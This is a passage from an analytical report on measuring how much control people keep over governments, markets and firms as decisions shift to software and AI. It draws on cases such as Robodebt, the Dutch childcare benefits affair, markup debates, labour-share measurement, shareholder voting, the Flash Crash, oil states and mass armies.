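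US immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, so the administration can replace them. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38 percent of the number serving beforehand. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that the judges the administration fired in New York on a single day in December 2025 had granted asylum in 85.5 percent of cases on average. Many of the judges who stayed also denied asylum more often. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters had a higher denial rate in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase among that group was 33 percentage points.

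By June 2026 judges were granting asylum in only 5.5 percent of cases. With an average that low, no more than a tenth of cases can go to judges who grant asylum at least 55 percent of the time. The differences between judges' grant rates therefore have to shrink, which by the usual measure means that officials have less discretion than before. In October, in a statement on fiscal year 2026, the agency that runs the courts praised its judges for hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly".

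An elected president has gained control over these judges, but whether control has increased overall depends on whose control we mean. Congress wrote the asylum law and required a decision on each person's claim. If judges deny strong claims to protect their jobs, Congress has lost some control to the president. Changes in the mix of applicants might explain part of the rise in denials. Grant rates had also already begun falling under the Biden administration, from over 50 percent to 32 percent.

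### When the rule becomes software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how automation moved discretion from caseworkers to the people who designed agencies' computer systems. Caseworkers once met applicants and judged each case. Later they filled in screens that led them through the decision. In the most automated agencies, such as those that handled Dutch student grants and traffic fines, software decided nearly every case, and the remaining staff answered questions and dealt with complaints. The system designers decided how to turn vague legal phrases into code, and Bovens and Zouridis worried that the legal and political checks on caseworkers had not been extended to these designers.

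Software removes differences between caseworkers, but it concentrates mistakes. If each of 1,000 caseworkers has an independent 5 percent chance of misreading a rule, about 50 of them will misread it, and colleagues or tribunals may notice that their decisions differ from the rest. If one software designer has a 5 percent chance of misreading it, there will probably be no mistake, but a mistake would affect everybody and leave no correct decisions to compare it with.

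Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. The welfare agency used tax records to look for people who had earned more than they reported. The records gave yearly income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits while out of work appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The system treated the apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its peak the automated system started about that many investigations in a week.

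The government used this method to unlawfully claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law. A royal commission reported in 2023 that cabinet had approved the scheme without learning of this warning. This is a classic principal–agent problem, in which officials (the agents) kept important information from cabinet (the principal).

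An appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing how the agency treated everyone else. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the agency could not base a debt on averaged income. The agency did not challenge the ruling in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt never heard of it. Legal aid lawyers then took cases to the Federal Court. In one, the agency cancelled the debt before a judge could rule. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the agency conceded another case and stopped relying on averages alone.

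In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, humans enforced a harsh rule that they believed left them no choice. Parents received an advance towards childcare costs and had to pay part themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also selected applications for checks using a self-learning model that took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff reviewed the cases the model selected, but Amnesty International found that they received no explanation of why a case had a high risk score.

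In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 families whose benefits the tax office had stopped in 2014. But for most of the 2010s the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule on repayments, so a count of court reversals would have suggested that officials were following the law. In October 2019, after years of pressure from parents, journalists and a few members of parliament, the court reversed its position and ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayments. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

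Smith and Yackee observe in *A New Measure of U.S. Public Agency Policy Discretion* that agency leaders act on a subjective understanding of how much discretion they have. The tax office's understanding of its own discretion was decisive in the Netherlands. On the Council of State's later reading, the office had had discretion throughout, and using more of it would have spared thousands of families. The software that selected parents was not the main cause of the harm, since parents it never selected faced the same rule.

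### What governments record about their use of AI

Governments have begun to publish lists of their AI systems, which could in principle show where discretion is moving. US federal agencies must publish an inventory every year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 11 agencies and found that the number of AI uses they reported rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. White House guidance from April 2025 gave agencies until April 2026 to provide human oversight, and a way to appeal where appropriate, for "high-impact" systems. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

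British departments publish records that describe how people use a system's output and how someone can ask for a review. The Dutch government's algorithm register, which the benefits affair helped bring about, has an entry for human intervention.

These lists are a poor measure of who decides. Each system counts once, so a tool that summarises documents for ten people counts as much as one that assesses a million benefit claims. A growing total may also mean that agencies are reporting more fully. Agencies describe their own human review procedures and rarely report how often a person disagreed with the system, let alone test whether the approval is real. The Dutch tax office could truthfully have written that its staff reviewed every case the model selected, but this would not have shown whether the review was a real check.

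The American inventories can also miss automated decisions because they exclude software that only follows rules written by people. An American version of Robodebt, which divided a yearly income by 26, would not have to be listed. The Dutch register accepts simple rule-based systems, so it is better suited to tracking the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described.

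## How much do people steer markets and firms?

Private firms decide most of what an economy produces, what it costs and who does the work, and nobody elects them. People can still influence firms by choosing what to buy, working or refusing to work, and voting as shareholders. Economists have kept long records of all three, though mostly to study competition and inequality, not control.

### Buyers

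In the 1930s the economist William Hutt popularised the term "consumer sovereignty" for the idea that buyers direct production, because firms that make what nobody wants lose money. Buyers' influence depends on how much they spend, so it is very unequal. Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm, estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners account for about half of consumer spending, though other estimates are much lower.

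Buyers also need somewhere else to go. Economists usually judge whether they have it from the markup, which is a product's price divided by its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). Under perfect competition the markup is 1, because rivals undercut anyone who charges more. Companies don't publish their marginal costs, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred markups from the accounts of listed American companies:

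markup = θ × sales ÷ cost of goods sold

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more of the inputs included in that cost. If θ is 0.85 and a firm sells goods worth 150 that cost it 100, its markup is 1.275, so its prices are 27.5 percent above marginal cost.

The average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, but the median did not change. Markups rose sharply at the firms where they were already highest, and those firms also gained market share.

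This became the best-known evidence that American firms had gained power over their customers, but it may largely reflect which firms were in the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, found that the original code dropped 27 percent of the observations, which the original article didn't mention. Most of these observations came from firms that don't report administrative expenses separately, such as Ford and Delta Airlines, and such firms tend to have lower markups. With the dropped observations restored and financial firms left out, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

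Benkard and colleagues had good reason to leave out financial firms, because the accounts record the interest a lender receives as sales but usually exclude the interest it pays from the cost of goods sold. Calculated from these accounts, the markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016.

De Loecker and his co-authors replied that a few drug companies caused the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got nearly the same results. They confirm that sales moved toward firms with high markups, but in their results the average firm's own markup fell. Buyers may have moved to those firms because they preferred the products, which would be an example of consumer sovereignty.

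Economists still disagree about the broader trend. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, maintains that markups have risen, and Baker and Scott Morton point out that studies using several quite different methods have found growing market power. *Trends in Competition in the United States* (Shapiro and Yurukoglu, 2024) sees no widespread decline in competition. *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviewed studies of single industries over long periods and found that technology explained more than weak antitrust enforcement did.

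Even an accurate markup would be a poor measure of buyers' control. Suppose the number of units people buy is 100 minus the price, each unit costs 20 to make, and everyone then becomes willing to pay 10 more.

| | Price | Units sold | Markup | Extra units made when people will pay 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, unit cost 20 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 10 |
| Monopoly, unit cost 20 | 60 | 40 | 3 | 5 |
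| Monopoly, unit cost 10 | 55 | 45 | 5.5 | 5 |

The monopolist responds half as much as competing firms would, so buyers have lost some but far from all of their control. When its costs fall, its markup nearly doubles, but its price drops and its production responds to buyers exactly as before. Something similar seems to have happened in American consumer goods. A working paper by Hendrik Döpper and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Not the worst news…* (2024), found that markups rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019, mainly because marginal costs fell. Real prices rose only slightly.

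Market concentration, which measures how far a few firms dominate sales, has a similar problem. A working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) found that American markets for particular products had become less concentrated since 1994, while broader sectors had become more so. This could happen if four products were each made by a different monopolist, and the two most efficient firms started making all four while the other two closed. The sector would then have two firms instead of four, but buyers of each product would have two sellers instead of one.

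None of these figures measures where buyers' wants come from. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that firms use advertising to create the wants they then satisfy. Evidence on television advertising suggests that consumers are less easily swayed than he thought. In a 2021 study of 288 brands, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman found that 10 percent more advertising raised a typical brand's sales by little more than 0.1 percent. That estimate is for a small increase in advertising, though, and buyers' wants might be quite different if there were no advertising at all.

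### Workers

The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work. Economists long thought it hardly changed. The statistician Arthur Bowley found that it was about the same in Britain in 1913 as in 1880, and in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle".

The main American series on the labour share begins in 1947 and covers nonfarm businesses. The share was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. It then fell to 52.8 percent by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter it was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier.

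Another official measure is employees' pay as a share of all income in the economy. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Pay can grow while its share falls if profits grow faster.

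The timing of the fall in the labor share doesn't fit well with AI as the cause, because most of the fall since 2000 came before the pandemic, and so before businesses used today's AI systems. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that the share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, much as it had fallen during earlier recoveries. This more recent fall happened within industries and did not come from growth in industries that employ few people. The paper found little sign of anything new, though it was written before the figure of 52.8 percent came out.

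The figures also change after publication. Statisticians first put the labour share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1 percent and later revised it to 53.7. That 0.4-point revision is a quarter of the post-pandemic fall that the New York economists were trying to explain.

### How the choice of measure changes the trend

Economists calculating a labour share have to decide what counts as pay and what counts as income. A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools. Some income only replaces worn-out machines and software (depreciation), so nobody can spend it. National accounts also count as income the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, which has nothing to do with bargaining between firms and workers.

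Take an imaginary economy with a total income of 100 in both an early year and a late one.

| Type of income | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 55 | 55 |
| Self-employed people's income | 15 | 9 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 16 |
| Homeowners' rent to themselves | 5 | 8 |
| Other profits, interest and rent | 15 | 12 |

The same figures produce very different labour shares:

| Method | Early year | Late year |
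|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of all income | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Count two-thirds of self-employed income as pay | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| Also subtract depreciation from total income | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Also subtract homeowners' rent | 76.5% | 80.3% |

The labour share is flat, barely moves, falls by 4 points or rises by almost 4, depending on which of four defensible methods you use.

The measured labour share depends partly on how it is calculated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the fall in the published labour share came from the way statisticians had estimated self-employed pay. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that, after subtracting depreciation, the long-run rise in capital's share of income came almost entirely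 from housing. The bureau's series already leaves out owner-occupied housing but does not subtract depreciation. Neither study covers the past decade, so they can't explain the latest fall. Anyone who uses the labour share as a baseline should at least fix the method in advance and calculate the share with and without depreciation.

### Why income is not influence

The labour share measures what workers receive, not what would happen if they withdrew their work. It is therefore only an indirect indicator of how much firms depend on workers, which is central to the forecast of Kulveit and colleagues.

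Suppose two factories each sell goods worth 100 and pay 30 in wages. If the workers in the first factory leave, production stops. The owner of the second could replace its workers with machines that rent for 31. The labour share is 30 percent in both factories, but workers in the second can't demand much more than a 3 percent raise before the owner replaces them. If the machines had rented for 60 a year earlier, those workers would have lost most of their bargaining power without any change in the labour share. The labour share would fall only once the owner cut wages or brought in the machines, after the workers had already lost influence. Surveys of how many employees use AI at work wouldn't detect the change either, because they don't measure what the employer could do without the employee.

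Strikes are a more direct record of workers using their power. The United States had 470 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 1952 and 31 in 2024. Union membership fell from 20 percent of employees in 1983 to about 10 percent in 2024. These declines probably reflect weaker bargaining power, but strike counts are as ambiguous a measure as congressional punishment of agencies, because workers whose threats always succeed never need to strike.

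German law used to reserve a third of board seats for workers' representatives, even in small stock corporations. A reform removed this requirement for small companies founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change and found that the seats had no detectable effect on wages or on the labour share. The representatives may have used their influence for other purposes, but they also had too few votes to win on their own. A count of seats and a measure of income would give opposite impressions of how much power these workers had.

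### Owners without control

Shareholders formally control a firm because they elect the board, which appoints the managers. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that shareholders no longer had actual control of big American companies. Shares had become so widely scattered that nobody owned enough to direct the managers, who in practice chose their own successors. Berle and Means classed 44 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies as under management control. These companies held 58 percent of the group's wealth.

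Berle and Means inferred that managers controlled a company when they found no large shareholder. This is risky because a family can hold shares through trusts and other companies. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974 that they had solid information for only half of the companies they classed as management-controlled, or 22 percent of the 200 companies they studied. Their measure also can't show whether managers ignored shareholders or, fearing a takeover, gave them what they wanted.

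*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) traced who owns the owners of companies. It started with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database and followed their shareholdings up and down through about 600,000 firms and people. The simplest of its three models for turning ownership into control gives anyone with more than half of a firm's shares full control of it and gives the other shareholders none.

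Suppose Anna owns 60 percent of one firm, which owns 60 percent of another, and each firm has a revenue of 100. Measured by revenue, she owns 60 of the first firm and 36 of the second (0.6 × 0.6 × 100), or 96 in total. She controls all 200, because she can decide what both firms do. Chains like this let control become far more concentrated than wealth.

Vitali and colleagues calculated that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over all these companies, measured by revenue. A core of about 1,300 firms at the centre of the network owned most of one another's shares. Within this core, 147 companies held nearly 40 percent of the control. Three-quarters of the core were financial firms.

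The calculation adds up what each of the 147 companies could do if it used its votes. Newspapers took the result to mean that these companies run the world, but the companies would have to agree to act together, and Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown that they ever had. Vitali and colleagues also define control as the chance of seeing one's own interest prevail in a firm's strategy. That definition would include what Barry called luck, since a shareholder who always agrees with the managers sees its interest prevail without affecting anything.

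Many of the financial firms hold shares for other people. A bank that keeps shares safe for a client usually votes only as the client instructs. An index fund buys shares in every company in a market index. The asset manager that runs it often decides how to vote, but must act in its clients' interest and has little to gain from the effort. If its fee is 0.05 percent a year and a well-judged vote raises the value of a $100 million holding by 1 percent, the clients gain $1 million and the manager earns an extra $500 a year.

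### Who casts the votes

Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held 5.2 percent of the average large American company in 1998 and 20.5 percent in 2017. Because many small shareholders don't vote, the three managers' 2017 holdings gave them about a quarter of the votes cast.

These votes can be decisive. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on its board against management's wishes, with the support of all three fund managers. It would very probably have lost if they had voted the other way. Such revolts are rare, partly because the fund managers don't have time for many. When Bebchuk and Hirst studied them, BlackRock had about 45 people overseeing its votes at more than 11,000 companies, or about one working day per company each year.

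Investors have long paid two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, for advice on how to vote their shares. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, decided to stop using such firms in the United States, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ. The system analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*. That is a more modest role than the one suggested by Torrenzano (2026), who wrote in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that the firm would "rely solely" on the platform, which makes it sound as if the AI casts the votes.

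Whether this reduces human control depends on how often the portfolio managers would vote differently from the system, and whether they do so when they should. The comparison should be with how asset managers voted before AI, not with an investor who reads every proposal. A business lobby, the American Council for Capital Formation, counted 175 asset managers that followed ISS's advice at least 95 percent of the time in 2017. Some may have agreed with ISS after careful thought, but many votes were probably close to automatic before AI was involved. If JPMorgan's portfolio managers accept 95 percent of Proxy IQ's recommendations, we won't know from that alone whether anything has changed.

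Some companies give outside shareholders very little to decide. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the AI company, filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. A further filing in October set out its voting rules, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

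This is nearly the reverse of what Berle and Means described, since the company's rules guarantee control to a few identifiable people, largely regardless of how much of the company they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that each founder has only a modest stake, and that they can give away the 80 percent of their shares they have pledged to charity without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it. An index of ownership would be almost useless here, and an index that recorded only whether humans were in charge would not show that public shareholders have almost no say.

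### A market that machines already run

Stock trading gives some idea of what happens when machines take over most decisions. By most estimates, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for at least half of American share trading by 2010. Many of the remaining trades went through programs that split large orders into small ones and chose when to send each. People still decided which strategies to run and how much money to risk, but did not approve individual trades.

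On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in the Flash Crash. According to the official investigation, traders were already nervous when a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders' volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program's sales would rise from about 900 a minute to about 2,700.

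High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone new was buying. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts when people were more closely involved. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent below its opening level, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent.

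Regulators had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987 to halt trading when prices fell too far, but these never triggered. An automatic rule at the futures exchange helped by pausing trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from their levels shortly before.

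Regulators then changed the rules so that trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. Separate limits apply to each share, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. The market-wide halts worked as intended four times in March 2020. The limits on individual shares worked less well on one day in August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 pauses and made it harder to work out what some funds were worth.

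These circuit breakers are a human veto in a limited sense. People set the limits beforehand and machines enforce them, because nobody would have time to decide on a halt during a crash like that of 2010. The veto also depends on conditions that few other decisions share. Prices give continuous warning of trouble, exchanges have the authority to halt trading for everyone at once, and they can cancel a bad trade the same afternoon, whereas a year of layoffs is much harder to reverse.

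A market-wide circuit breaker also works only for the problem its designers had in mind. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million while its staff tried to find the fault. The circuit breakers didn't help because the market as a whole hadn't crashed.

The share of trades that computers make would have been a misleading indicator of human control. It was about as high the day before the Flash Crash as on the day itself, and the new limits gave people back some control without lowering that share. How quickly people can stop the market is more informative, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the market. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he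 meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

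## What happened when rulers needed people less, or more?

Governments may heed people partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. If so, that need should fall before policy stops following public opinion, and measures of dependence could give earlier warning than measures of policy. This works only if dependence produces control, which some historical cases can help test. Oil gave some rulers an income that hardly depended on their people, while railways and industrial war made others need millions of soldiers.

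### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a government that gets much of its income from abroad, for example by selling oil, a rentier state. Its rulers can keep taxes low, which may give people less reason to demand a say, and can spend the money on winning support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports five years earlier, taking account of income, religion, earlier democracy score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

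Each extra percentage point of national income that came from fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035 points. In Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of national income, that lowered the score by roughly 1.5 points. The model predicts a much smaller drop in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the score would fall by 0.93 if income had been $800 per person, and by 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

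Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 17 percent. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many people, were not associated with less democracy. Both results fit the idea that rulers who depend on people have to respond to them. But oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces. Oil money makes a ruler less dependent on people and better able to repress them, and we can't tell from a democracy score which of these made a country less democratic.

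Oil countries may also have been undemocratic for older reasons. When Ross removed permanent differences between countries, oil no longer had a significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They plotted democracy against resource income in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in only 8 of them and to rise in 19. The other 26 had no clear pattern. In their main regression, which covered 163 countries, oil went with slightly more democracy.

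Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7 percent for countries without oil and 1.6 percent for those with it. At those rates, a dictatorship without oil would have had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 29 percent for one with oil.

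Andersen and Ross trace the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. Until then foreign companies had kept much of the profit. According to one study they cite, the governments' share rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

### Why the oil studies disagree

The studies disagree largely because they compare oil states with different things. Suppose the democracy scores of an oil state and its neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 100, change as follows.

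| | Before the oil money | After the oil money |
|---|---|---|
| Oil state | 20 | 30 |
| Similar states without oil | 30 | 60 |

If we compare the countries only after the oil money arrived, oil seems to have lowered the oil state's score by 30 points, but 10 points of that gap already existed. If we compare the oil state with its own past, as Haber and Menaldo's graphs do, its score rose by 10 points and oil looks harmless. If we compare the oil state's change with its neighbours' change, oil lowered its score by 20 points. This last comparison is the best of the three, but it assumes that without oil the state would have changed as much as its neighbours did.

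Haber and Menaldo's regressions compare countries, but they estimate a single constant effect over two centuries. No country produced much oil before 1918, and few governments kept most of the profit from it before the 1970s. The estimate would therefore greatly understate an effect that began around 1980.

The later effect is not very secure either. Andersen and Ross tried many starting years and found that the estimate depends on which one is used. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers democracy by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect starts after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts after 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries. Much of the world's oil is also in the Middle East, where the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s had little effect, perhaps for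 reasons other than oil. In Ross's original model, allowing for differences between regions cut the effect of oil by 40 percent, though it remained significant.

Most researchers now accept a narrower claim. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it helps dictatorships survive. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on government finances and found that the harm comes from changes in government revenue, not from a country's resource income as such. This fits the timing that Andersen and Ross found, since the change in the 1970s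 was in who received the money.

### Soldiers and the vote

Armies offer a test of the opposite case, in which rulers needed people more. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to live off the land it marched through, so an army of a million men would soon have starved. After 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in war, the share of the population under arms in wartime rose by about 2 percentage points. The eighteenth-century average had been 1.6 percent, so the share more than doubled. After 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets accurately, the share fell by about as much, though the great powers fought few wars in that period. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference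 across the 13 countries.

Technology changed how many soldiers rulers needed, for reasons that had little to do with democracy. If people gain more control over rulers who need them more, the vote should have spread with mass armies, and sometimes it did. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

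But Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813 and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Japan and Russia adopted conscription in the 1870s, when neither had an elected national parliament. Britain gave most men the vote before it conscripted anyone, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

Rulers who need soldiers can also change what people want. A working paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argues that governments that switched to mass armies provided more public services and promoted a common national identity so that people would accept having to fight. The services look like a response to what people wanted, but promoting a national identity looks more like manufacturing opinion.

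The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis disputes the idea that needy rulers bargained away their power. She argues that in medieval and early modern Europe, representative institutions failed where rulers were weak and their subjects had strong bargaining power. In her view, a parliament needs a ruler strong enough to make powerful people attend and pay taxes.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

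The evidence linking mass armies to taxes is better. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. Countries that mobilised for mass war taxed large inheritances much more heavily, but extending the vote made little difference. Scheve and Stasavage argue that conscription made people feel that the rich should pay more, since the poor had died fighting. Governments may also have taxed the rich simply because the wars had left governments in debt and the rich had money.

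Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated these explanations by comparing places within one country, where the national debt was the same for everyone. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in the death rate of local conscripts, the vote share of left-wing parties was 0.47 points higher between 1918 and 1935. Members of parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the link was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered as well.

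This is good evidence that sacrifice affected policy, but weaker evidence that need did. By 1918 the army no longer needed these men, and their families influenced parliament through the vote. Sacrifice also doesn't always push politics in the same direction. Tchaouchev cites a German study in which places with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020), a study of up to 18 countries, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it.

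The period after 1970 is at least as relevant to AI, because great powers then needed fewer soldiers. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France suspended conscription around the turn of the century, and neither took the vote away from anyone. But high taxes on the rich, a policy associated with the need for soldiers, did not last. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. According to EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage link the decline to fading memories of mass war. Other things changed too, including how easily capital could move abroad.

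### Fear of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed instead that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution.

Suppose the poor can credibly threaten to revolt in one year out of ten, and a successful revolt would be worth 4 a year to them. The elite can pay them 10 in the year they threaten revolt, but if it pays nothing in the other nine, the average is only 1 a year, which is too little to prevent a revolt. A promise of 5 every year would be enough, but nobody would believe it, because the elite has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set taxes in years without a threat too.

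Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this account in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using European data from 1820 to 1938. A country's own unrest is a poor measure of the threat of revolution, because reform might prevent unrest or encourage it. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries instead, and found that these made governments more likely to extend the vote. They also found some evidence that war had the same effect. News of a revolution nearby might persuade reformers as well as frighten elites, so the result doesn't prove that fear was the cause.

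The two accounts imply different warning signs. If the need for soldiers won people the vote, we should watch the size of armies. If rulers' fear of revolt did, we should watch how easily a government could put one down. The accounts overlap because a government that fears a revolt depends on police and soldiers willing to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson's account is more hopeful in one respect, since the vote was valuable because it would outlast the threat that produced it.

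### Experiments with taxes

Rulers don't choose at random whom to tax, which makes historical evidence hard to interpret. An experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, avoided this problem because the government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, out of 356 in the study. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Jonathan Weigel, 2020) reports that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also raised the share of people who attended a public meeting with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 16 percent.

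If the campaign had affected only people who paid, more than two in five of them would have had to start participating because of the tax. It seems more likely that the campaign also affected people who didn't pay. Perhaps a visit from a tax collector made the government look capable enough to be worth talking to. In that case, participation rose because the state seemed stronger, rather than because it needed money.

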